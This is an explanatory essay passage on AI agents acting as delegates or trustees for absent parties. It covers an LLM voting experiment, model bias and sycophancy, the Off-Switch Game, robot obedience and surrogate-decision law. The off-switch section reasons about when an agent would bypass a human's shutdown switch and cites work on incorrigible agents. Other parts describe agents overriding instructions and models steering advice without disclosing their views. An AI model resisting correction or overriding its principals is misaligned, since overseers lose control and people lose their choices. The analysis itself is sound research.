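With α = 0.5, the total for passing is 40 + 25 + 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + 1.875, or about 93.1. The total for failing is about 108.4, so the trustee votes no. With α = 0.9, the totals are 252.1 and 244.3, and the trustee votes yes. The vote changes at an α of about 0.81.

Suppose under the second method the owner's short-term scores are 40 if the policy passes and 60 if it fails, and her long-term scores are 60 and 50. With α = 0.9, the printed formula gives 42 for passing and 59 for failing, so the trustee votes no, although the first formula gave a yes at the same α. Lowering α to 0.1 gives 58 and 51, so the trustee votes yes.

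The discrepancy matters because Fulay and colleagues averaged their results over both methods at each value of α and treated α = 1 as the long-term setting. Most likely, they swapped the weights by mistake when writing out the second formula but used the correct weights in their calculations. If the calculations followed the printed formula, the averages mix far-sighted votes with short-sighted ones.

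### How the votes changed

On contested policies, all four models matched their default votes more often as trustees than as delegates. The table gives the percentage of votes that matched the default, using the long-term setting for the trustee.

| Contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
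| Republican profiles | 19 | 62 |
| Independent profiles | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic profiles | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

The defaults on these policies were mostly liberal. All four models favoured more immigration, for instance, and average support for it rose from 59 percent of the delegate votes to 92 percent of the trustee votes. In a few cases, agreement with the default fell instead. Claude Sonnet's default opposed considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, and agreement with that position fell from 70 percent of its delegate votes to 60 percent of its trustee votes.

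Republican profiles account for the whole net shift. They make up 36 of the 100 voters, and their 43-point change alone would raise the overall average by about 15 points, slightly more than the actual rise of about 14. Democratic profiles moved a little away from the default, so the trustee did more than replace each vote with the model's own answer. It made the voters more alike, and the distance between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24.

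On the consensus policies, switching from delegate to trustee raised agreement with the experts from 68 to 87 percent among Republicans and from 79 to 88 percent among voters earning under $50,000. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Agreement with the experts rose 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 points for Claude Haiku, but fell slightly for GPT-4o mini.

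The reversed wordings show what went wrong with GPT-4o mini. As a trustee, it voted for higher tariffs on behalf of 97 percent of the voters under one wording, and for low tariffs on behalf of all of them under the other. Claude Haiku voted to ban genetically modified food on behalf of 86 percent and to allow it on behalf of everyone. These models tended to score whatever the question proposed as good for the voter. This tendency cannot explain the shift towards the default on contested policies, because the averages cover both wordings and a trustee that always voted yes would match the default only about half the time. But it does cast doubt on the scores, at least those from the smaller models.

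### Fictional voters

Fulay and colleagues list the synthetic profiles first among the study's limitations. Carlos Ramirez and the others profiled are fictional, so nobody can ask them how they would vote or observe how their lives turn out over thirty years. The experiment measured how much one set of model outputs differed from another. It did not test whether the delegates voted as the people they represented would have, or whether the trustees' votes would have benefited those people.

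Having a model write the voters' profiles may also distort the result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American presidential elections with several kinds of profile. Profiles with only census facts came closest to the real results. The more of a profile the model wrote, the further left the simulated vote moved, until in one simulation of the 2024 election every state went Democratic. Fulay and colleagues used free-form biographies, the kind that did worst. However, their sample contains nearly as many Republicans as Democrats, which should limit the shift to the left.

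The delegate half of the experiment can be tested with data from real people. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the details of respondents to American election surveys and compared the predicted votes with the reported ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted about 85 percent of the votes of 5,141 respondents in 2020. But across three elections it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and predicted a gap between men and women about three times the real one. Asking five times and taking the majority did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents. An instruction to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them.

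If models exaggerate the differences between parties in the same way, the delegates in the earlier experiment were too partisan. Real Republicans would then agree with the models' defaults more than 19 percent of the time, and part of the 43-point shift would be due to the delegates' exaggeration.

Predictions can be much worse on less familiar questions. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students explained their views to agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents then voted on ten shareholder proposals that the students had already voted on. On average, the agents matched their students 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals, and both of those students had pushed their agent towards hard questions or argued with it.

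### The good of society and the good of the voter

Fulay and colleagues asked about the good of society to get the default, but about the good of one voter to get the trustee's scores. These questions have different aims, in Rehfeld's terms, so a trustee vote can match the default for reasons other than bias.

One of the paper's examples is Margaret Thompson, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. The resulting vote agrees with GPT-4o's default, but it is also reasonable given her finances. Trustee votes cast for low-income people might well move towards the default on pensions, housing and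 healthcare even if the model had no political leanings, because these people stand to gain from those policies.

Margaret's vote changed because the model estimated her well-being instead of predicting her choice. The weight on the long term made no difference, since her scores favour the pension at every value of α. That weight did matter for Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. Without it, the scores were 75 and 50, so her vote depends on whether the short or long term counts for more.

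Well-being also leaves out much of what people vote for. Some of the prompts told the model to consider money, relationships, happiness and career, but none mentioned the voter's convictions about what is fair to others. Margaret may oppose the pension because she thinks it is bad for the country, even though she knows she would benefit. Burke's trustee could at least have argued with her about that, since he too aimed at the good of the country. A better experiment would give the delegate, the trustee and the default the same aim, such as the good of the country.

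### Expertise or bias

The results on the consensus policies are the main evidence that trustees might decide better. But on those policies the models' defaults already agreed with the experts, so any vote that moved towards the experts also moved towards the default. A trustee with real expertise and a trustee that repeated its default would have voted the same way. Fulay and colleagues acknowledged the overlap but still took the shift as a sign of potentially better-informed decisions.

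The paper reports no exceptions to the overlap, but there was one. Claude Sonnet's default was no both on allowing genetically modified food "because they are safe to consume" and on banning it. One pair of inconsistent answers cannot show whether the votes reflect expertise or bias. Testing that would take a set of policies on which a model's default contradicts a firm expert consensus. Votes that moved towards the experts would then be evidence of expertise, and votes that moved towards the default would be evidence of bias.

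### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Advising or Convincing?*, putting 220 contested questions to six current models. They first forced each model to pick a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side or to advise a user who leaned towards one.

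When asked to argue, all six models made a strong case for either side, with almost no trace of their own preference. When asked for advice, they followed the user less closely and differed greatly from one another. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others still mostly went along with the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. All six pushed their own side more than four times harder on moral dilemmas than on public policy.

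Arguing an assigned side resembles a delegate's work, and giving advice is closer to a trustee's. The results therefore support the broader claim that a model's own leanings affect its answers when it has to judge, although Pradhan and colleagues did not ask any model to vote or to estimate anyone's welfare. They also found causal evidence, which the earlier experiment lacked. In three models whose internals they could alter, they found a pattern of activity that distinguished agreement with the user from disagreement. Shifting the activity against that pattern reversed the advice in two of the three.

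Users would have trouble noticing this influence, because the model did not disclose a view of its own in 85 percent of the replies that criticised the user's position. A model can also give a neutral reply when it does have a leaning. When forced to choose on public policy, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4 percent, yet their advice looked almost the same.

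The default is also a less stable baseline than the experiment assumed. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person asking a plain political question would prefer. On average they named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent, so a default may partly be a guess at what the questioner wants to hear. Defaults also vary with the questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 41 models with 60,000 American voters and placed every model on the Democratic side. However, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that on Swiss referendums most models were closest to Die Mitte and the FDP, which are centre and centre-right parties.

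### Parties who cannot be polled

The main danger for absent parties is that a model will fill gaps in the evidence with its default. This applies to delegates as well as trustees, because a delegate without a recorded wish has to predict one. Models use stated views when they have them. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* tested voting advice on 36,300 synthetic Japanese voters and found that a voter's policy preferences outweighed every other factor.

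Models' answers become more alike when they have less information about the people they represent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public website where AI agents join debates for users who are away. On a measure where 1 is the maximum, average similarity was 0.745 for opinions the agents wrote from stored notes about their users and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of the topic.

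The retired teacher can no longer give such an interview. She left an instruction about the care home, so a delegate has nothing to predict. But if her agent acts as a trustee and scores her well-being in each place, the model's general bias towards safety or independence could decide the question while appearing to be a judgment about her. Her daughter could test for this by asking the same model where people with dementia should live, then having it score other patients with similar risks but different attachments to their homes. If the answer never changed, it would probably reflect the model's default, unless the danger were great enough to outweigh any attachment.

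Someone would also have to choose α for the teacher. A low value gives more weight to the comfort of her own kitchen this month, and a high one gives more weight to protecting her from a fall next year. Voters could say how much they care about each. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users when a system acts as a trustee, but the teacher could no longer understand the notice or object to it.

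The experiment's delegate condition would be meaningless for people not yet born, because someone would have to invent their biographies. The shift among Republican profiles was visible only because the trustee's votes could be compared with delegate votes. A trustee for future people could move just as far from what they would want, and there would be no such comparison to reveal it.

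## Calculating when to follow a recorded wish and when to judge

The voting experiment showed how much a model's trustee votes can differ from its delegate votes, but not which votes served people better. Several mathematical models address that question by specifying what the agent knows and how often the person instructing it makes mistakes.

### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a robot that works for a human over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want the human to be satisfied, but only the human knows what satisfies her. Every action has features, such as its price or speed, and its reward to her is a weighted sum of them:

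reward(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θₙφₙ(a)

Each φ is a feature of action a, and each θ is the weight she gives to that feature. The robot has to work out the weights from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

A blindly obedient robot carries out the latest order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best. Milli and colleagues proved that an inferring robot with correct assumptions, acting on its average estimate of the weights, can expect to do at least as well as the obedient one. Obeying is always among its options, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. They also proved that blind obedience is best only if the human never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the inferring robot eventually gains over the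 obedient one, although it learns more slowly from her orders.

Suppose the retired teacher, before her illness, bought groceries through her agent for a year, always in small quantities, and then one evening ordered forty tins of peaches. An obedient agent would buy forty, while an agent that infers her intent would buy four, which is probably what she meant.

The result can reverse when the robot's model omits something the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that were missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. The teacher's agent would make this mistake if she had invited her old class to tea and its model covered price and waste but not hospitality. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still outperformed a blindly obedient one.

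A feature missing from the agent's model could also decide whether she moves to the care home. Suppose the agent considers only safety, company and cost, and assumes that people want more of the first two and less of the third. If the care home is better on all three, no set of weights can make staying in her house the best choice. An inferring robot never follows an order that no weights could justify, so the agent would override her instruction however firmly she had given it.

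Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features. A robot can estimate the weights by choosing those that make the human's orders most likely. After a single order it has no other evidence, so it should nearly always agree with that order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have agreed had that order been its first. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders reduced the losses from missing features and added none when the model was complete.

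The proofs assume that the human's preferences stay fixed and that she keeps giving orders. The teacher gave many orders about groceries but only one about care homes, and her preferences may have changed since. People not yet born give no orders, so an agent acting for them would keep the weights its designers gave it and could not run the test.

The inferring robot also differs from Burke's trustee because it follows its prediction of what the person wants. The theorem supports doing what someone probably meant rather than what she literally said, but it doesn't support overriding what she really wants on the grounds that something else would be better for her.

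### When to accept correction

An agent that departs from orders needs some reason to let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action without knowing whether it would help or harm a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow or block the action. If the human blocks only harmful actions, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, because the robot learns from a block that the action would have done harm.

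Humans also block good actions and allow bad ones. For that case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They showed that waiting is best when:

average slope of π(U) > |μ| × Pr(C) / σ²

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left side measures how strongly her approval rises with U. The right side is large when the robot is confident and small when it is unsure. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler pressing the off switch would reveal almost nothing about how well the car was driving, so the car should not offer the switch. If approval falls on average as U rises, waiting is never the best choice.

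In the original game, the human who controls the switch is also the beneficiary, so her approval depends on what is good for her. The teacher's daughter controls the switch on someone else's behalf, and her approval may depend on the fees.

Asking the daughter first can be worse than moving the teacher at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent move is worth 10 to the teacher if she would have wanted it and −12 if not, and that the agent puts the chance that she would at 60 percent. Moving her at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Asking first would be worth 6 if the person asked always knew the answer, because that person would block every unwanted move, but only 0.6 if they tossed a coin. The daughter has to be right more than about 56 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, for asking her to be better than acting at once.

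An agent that cared only about the teacher, and thought the daughter less reliable than that, would therefore have a reason to bypass the switch. But the agent may be wrong about both of them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that errors in an agent's model of what people value can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands, so the agents most in need of correction may be the ones that resist it. Making the agent respect the switch whatever it thinks of the daughter is safer, but does not ensure that she uses the switch well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting human correction and producing a net benefit are logically independent.

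Even a daughter who wanted only what was best for her mother might know too little. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that have the same goal but different information. In one example, an assistant can see which version of an operating system some code will run on, while only the user knows which version the computer has. If the assistant always asks the user, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs code that would fail harmlessly on the wrong version and asks only about code that could crash the computer, the expected payoff is 1.75.

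If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. The agent should therefore send the daughter the sensor readings and the record of falls along with its recommendation. Partial messages are less reliable. Garber and colleagues found that with limited communication, the agent's best strategy is sometimes to defer less.

### When unaccountable judgment does better

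In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole asked when a society should give decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. In their model, someone chooses between two actions in each of two periods. Voters think one action is more likely to be right, and it is right with probability p. An official knows which action is right but shares the voters' interests only with probability π. Both probabilities are at least one half.

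If voters decide, they choose the popular action both times and can expect 2p right decisions. An official with a guaranteed job for both periods, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, follows her own preference and makes an expected 2π right decisions. A politician has to win re-election after the first period. If she values office more than getting her way, and voters will not learn in time whether she was right, she chooses the popular action to keep her job. She then follows her own preference in the second period, for an expected total of p + π.

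That total lies between the other two, so the politician is never the best choice in these conditions. With p = 0.55 and π = 0.7, voters deciding for themselves get 1.1 right decisions, the politician gives them 1.25 and the judge 1.4. The unaccountable judge does best when π exceeds p, that is, when the judge is more likely to share the voters' interests than popular opinion is to be right.

If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the first decision was right, even an official who doesn't share their interests will choose the right action to stay in office. Elections also help when officials care little about keeping their jobs, because voters can remove those whose interests seem to differ from their own.

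The case for the judge seems to apply to absent parties, since nobody may ever learn whether a decision was right for them. Like the politician, a company that wants to keep the daughter's subscription has a motive to favour what she already wants, in this case by building an agent that recommends it. But the missing feedback also makes it hard to learn π, and the judge is only as good as π. Voters can at least compare candidates' records with their own interests, but nobody can reliably do this for people who do not exist yet, so even the assumption that π is at least one half may be false.

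Maskin and Tirole also considered voters who dislike risk, who should prefer two judges serving one period each to a single judge serving both, if replacing a judge costs nothing. The expected number of right decisions is the same, but the two decisions no longer depend on one person's preferences. When thousands of agents run on the same language model, far more decisions depend on one set of leanings.

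### Noisy records and biased judgments

Another example with invented numbers shows the danger of shared leanings. Suppose 10,000 people with dementia each have an agent that must decide how many hours of paid care a week its owner would have wanted. Each person left a recorded figure. These figures are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 hours. The agents can also make their own judgments, which are 1 hour too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour.

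Mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, so it counts large misses heavily. It equals the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, which gives 4 for the record and 2 for the judgment. A mixture can do better than either. If the agent gives weight w to the record and the rest to its judgment, and the two errors are independent, the mean squared error is:

4w² + 2(1 − w)²

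This is lowest at w = 1/3, where it equals about 1.33.

| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Average miss across 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0, give or take 0.02 |
| Judgment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, give or take 0.01 |
| One third record, two thirds judgment | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.67, give or take 0.01 |

The ranking is different in the last column. Independent misses largely cancel when many people's figures are added, so the records' average miss has a standard deviation of 2/√10,000, or 0.02 hours. The judgments' random errors also largely cancel, but their bias remains. Agents relying on judgment alone would buy a total of about 10,000 hours of unwanted care every week, while the total from the records would typically be off by about 200 hours in either direction. Someone who cared only about the total should give the records more than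 99.9 percent of the weight.

The cancelling matters where individual errors are added together, as in votes, public budgets and the demand for carers. It doesn't help an individual whose own record is off by 4 hours.

Using several companies' models may not remove a shared bias. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50 percent will always miss in the same direction. But if the models' errors are equally variable, averaging the three forecasts cuts the error variance by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. The average also keeps any bias that all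 three share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Both studies used older models and questions with known answers, so they don't directly measure shared bias about what absent people want. They do suggest that models will not become more independent of one another just by improving.

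The care-hours example favours the records partly because it assumes that their errors are independent and average zero. If nearly everyone who writes such an instruction underestimates how much help they will need, the records share a bias too. Mixing the record with the judgment also helps less when they share errors. If their random errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the agent based its judgment partly on the same old notes, the best mixture would have a mean squared error of 1.75 instead of 1.33.

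Feedback would also change the weights. An agent could make judgments for 100 people who can still answer, compare those judgments with their answers, and estimate its bias to within about 0.1 hours. Subtracting the bias would cut the judgment's mean squared error to 1, and the record should then get only a fifth of the weight. This works only if the bias is the same for people who can no longer answer, which is hard to check.

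Averaging also works only for quantities an agent can adjust, such as hours of care, and not for a choice between staying at home and moving to a care home. The calculation also treats a recorded wish purely as evidence of a person's preferences, but she may care that others follow her instruction even when their guess about those preferences would be more accurate.

### The value of waiting

When the agent cannot average, it may be able to wait. The permanent move is worth 10 to the teacher if she would have wanted it, which has probability 0.6, and −12 if not, so moving her now has an expected value of 1.2. The agent could instead hire a night carer for a month while old friends and the daughter explain what she would have wanted. The delay would reduce the value of a wanted move to 8, but the agent would drop an unwanted one, for a value of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

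The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed development that nobody can undo, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the model. A planner chooses in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it, and learns the later benefits only when the second period begins. Analysts often replaced the unknown benefits with their averages, a habit to which Fisher admitted. This undervalues preservation, because a planner who waits can choose the better use once the facts are known:

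E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E is the expected value, and the difference between the two sides is the option value, or quasi-option value. In the teacher's case, the left side is 4.8. Moving her a month later without new information would be worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0, the same as never moving her, so the right side is 0 and the difference is 4.8. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the best decision available now, which gives 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6.

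Waiting helps only if the agent learns something, so it beats moving her now only if the friends and the daughter have more than a 25 percent chance of settling the question. The agent should also move her at once if it is already more than about 86 percent sure she would have wanted to be moved.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the 1974 model assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts can be learned only by acting. Nobody can learn how the teacher would settle in the care home if she never goes there. A short stay, with the house kept ready for her return, would show this, although it would break her instruction.

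Delay can also do irreversible harm. A 10 percent chance of a fall that would harm the teacher by 36 would cancel the whole gain of 3.6. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids sunk costs but lets irreversible warming continue.

For people not yet born, waiting can leave a decision to those who will live with it, which is also the aim of Thompson's democratic trusteeship. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applied this idea to uncertainty about future preferences and found that it can provide a strong motive for conservation. The argument assumes that future people will know more about their own wishes than people do now, and that the choice will still be open when they can make it. It does not require anyone to predict what they will want.

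## How decisions are made for patients who have lost capacity

Doctors often have to give urgent treatment to people who cannot say what they want. A patient may be unconscious after a crash, or too confused to follow an explanation of the surgery she needs. A surrogate, usually a relative or a doctor, then decides for her. Such patients tend to leave more evidence of their wishes than any other party who cannot speak, and lawyers and doctors have spent decades working out how surrogates should use it.

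### The usual order of standards

An advance directive is an instruction that people record while they are competent, for use if they lose capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the prevailing view is that a surrogate should follow a directive if there is one. Without one, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have, based on her past choices and values. If there is too little evidence for that, or the patient was never competent, the surrogate should use the best interests standard and decide by what is good for her.

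The order from directive to substituted judgment to best interests runs from delegate to trustee. A surrogate who carries out a directive is a delegate following an expressed wish. A surrogate who uses substituted judgment follows a predicted wish, and the patient cannot correct a wrong prediction. A surrogate who decides by the patient's best interests is a trustee. The delegate role comes first because medical ethics generally puts respect for patients' autonomy above doing them good, and extends that respect to choices they made before they lost capacity.

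A surrogate who applies the best-interests standard can consider the patient's own point of view. The encyclopedia entry describes a child who loves painting or dancing but cannot weigh up two treatments, one of which would make that activity impossible. Her interests depend partly on what she loves. A trustee can still override such an attachment if it would ruin other things she cares about and she cannot see this.

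### England's Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, arranges the same standards differently. It presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision does not prove otherwise. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Anyone acting for them must do so in their best interests.

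The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions and circumstances. Section 4 instead lists what the decision-maker must consider, including the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement she made while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. The decision-maker must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, involve her as far as practicable, and consult her carers. Substituted judgment therefore becomes part of assessing best interests instead of a separate step before it.

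Section 4 does not rank these considerations. A decision-maker who has considered the person's wishes may still decide against them, and complies with the section if he reasonably believes the result is best for her. Two conscientious people could read the same file and reach opposite decisions. Those who favour the delegate model object to the English approach mainly because a wish carries only as much weight as the decision-maker chooses to give it.

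Advance refusals of treatment are an exception. An adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and a valid and applicable refusal has the same force as a competent patient's refusal at the time of treatment, even if the doctors think the treatment would be best. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the patient must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

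A refusal is no longer binding if the patient withdrew it while she had capacity or has done something clearly inconsistent with it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she did not anticipate have arisen and would have changed her decision. That condition resembles the special reason the retired teacher's agent would need under Pitkin's rule.

But the teacher's instruction concerns where she lives, and the Act makes only refusals of medical treatment binding. Under section 4, her instruction counts as a written statement, which a decision-maker must consider but may override.

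The Act gives more force to the wishes of people who lack capacity when the decision is about research on them. A researcher must ask someone who cares for the person, or takes an interest in her welfare, what she would have wanted. If they say she would have declined, the researcher must leave her out. A predicted refusal can therefore keep the teacher out of a research project, though not out of a care home. This is probably because research often benefits other people, so the risk is greater that someone will use her for their own ends. The Act also gives nobody the power to vote on her behalf in a public election.

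### The UN committee's alternative

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors a human rights treaty, rejected the best-interests standard for adults altogether in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The comment is the committee's interpretation of the treaty's article on equality before the law.

The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and have one's choices count in law. It holds that everyone has full legal capacity, however limited their decision-making skills. It objects to tests like the English one because assessors apply them in ways that discriminate against disabled people, and because the tests rest on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge how someone else's mind works. The committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions,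 for example with simpler information, help from a trusted friend, or ways to communicate without speech.

If significant efforts still do not reveal what someone wants, the committee requires decisions to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgement of the person's best interests. The teacher's agent would have to infer what she wants from her instruction, her old letters and her present behaviour taken together. It would count the risk of a fall only as far as that risk would matter to her, since the committee also defends people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

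Under the comment, states must abolish "substitute decision-making". It originally defined this as a system in which the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone other than that person can appoint the decision-maker, and decisions follow objective best interests instead of the person's own will. A correction from the United Nations (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one of these features is now enough. A country can no longer defend its guardianship law by pointing out that guardians must follow the person's wishes. The committee has kept to this position, and a compilation from the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes its recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and all other forms of substituted decision-making.

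Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, objects that the committee has given little guidance on what its standard means. Skowron argues that it is a mistake to equate the best interpretation with the most accurate one, as readers sometimes do. The difference matters when a person's wishes conflict. Suppose a man who always insisted that he never wanted to be a burden now clings to his daughter and begs her not to leave. An accurate account of his will and preferences would include both facts, but it would not settle what she should do.

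The standard is also hard to apply when an unconscious patient arrives without papers or relatives to indicate what she would want. The surrogate would have to assume that she wants what most people want, which is close to the generic version of best interests. Calling this assumption an interpretation of her will could make the surrogate's own judgment harder to notice and challenge.

### A 2026 ruling on contentment as consent

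Reform of the English system has been slow. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the Act's main code of practice dates from 2007 and that the government never proceeded with a replacement drafted in 2022. The biggest recent change came from a court and concerned confinement rather than treatment.

European human rights law entitles people who are deprived of their liberty to have a court review their detention. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that this right covered people who lacked capacity if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, however content they seemed. On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven justices unanimously overruled that decision. They held that someone who lacks capacity can still give "valid consent" to confinement by expressing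 wishes and feelings. She needs only enough awareness of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer consent.

This gives more weight to what people want now, which sounds like a step towards the UN committee's position, but people whom the law treats as consenting lose the safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (*Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, Local Government Lawyer). Wells (2026) wrote in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court had arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention except by the law of the land.

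The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It tells them to look for attempts to leave or refusals of care, and to consider whether sedation, fear or a wish not to be a burden might be hiding an objection. They should also take account of what the person wanted earlier. This would matter for the teacher if she seemed cheerful after moving to a care home with locked doors, because her cheerfulness could remove the need for an independent review even though she had written that she never wanted to live in one.

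### Margo's directive

The best-known case of conflict between past and present wishes is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. The conflict would arise if she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

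Under the usual order of standards, Margo would be allowed to die. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the law first developed advance directives for conditions such as the persistent vegetative state, in which patients have no present interests that could conflict with their earlier ones. Margo does have present interests, because she enjoys her life.

Dworkin argued for following the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) held that we should respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives according to their own values, even if they don't know their own interests best. Society already lets people smoke when they admit that smoking is bad for them. If respect for choices depended on people knowing their own interests best, Margo's directive would deserve little weight, because she wrote it about a condition she had never experienced.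 But someone with serious dementia can no longer shape their life according to their own values, so Margo's directive is the last decision that deserves that kind of respect.

Dworkin considered a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but begs for one when he needs it. If the man is competent, Dworkin thought, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him and they are sure he would be appalled after recovering, they should withhold it. Dworkin concluded that only a competent change of mind cancels an earlier decision.

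The comparison suggests that competence matters. But in both versions the man could return to his old convictions and judge what the doctors did. Margo never will, so the example does not show that an earlier decision still binds someone in her position.

Dworkin also denied that treatment would be good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon's painting, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own values. A critical interest can outlast awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. If Margo believed that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, then on Dworkin's view they would do so even when she could no longer understand that belief. His argument assumes that the values she formed while competent remain her most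 important interests after she stops understanding them, and that she is the same person throughout. He accepted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if she were not the same person.

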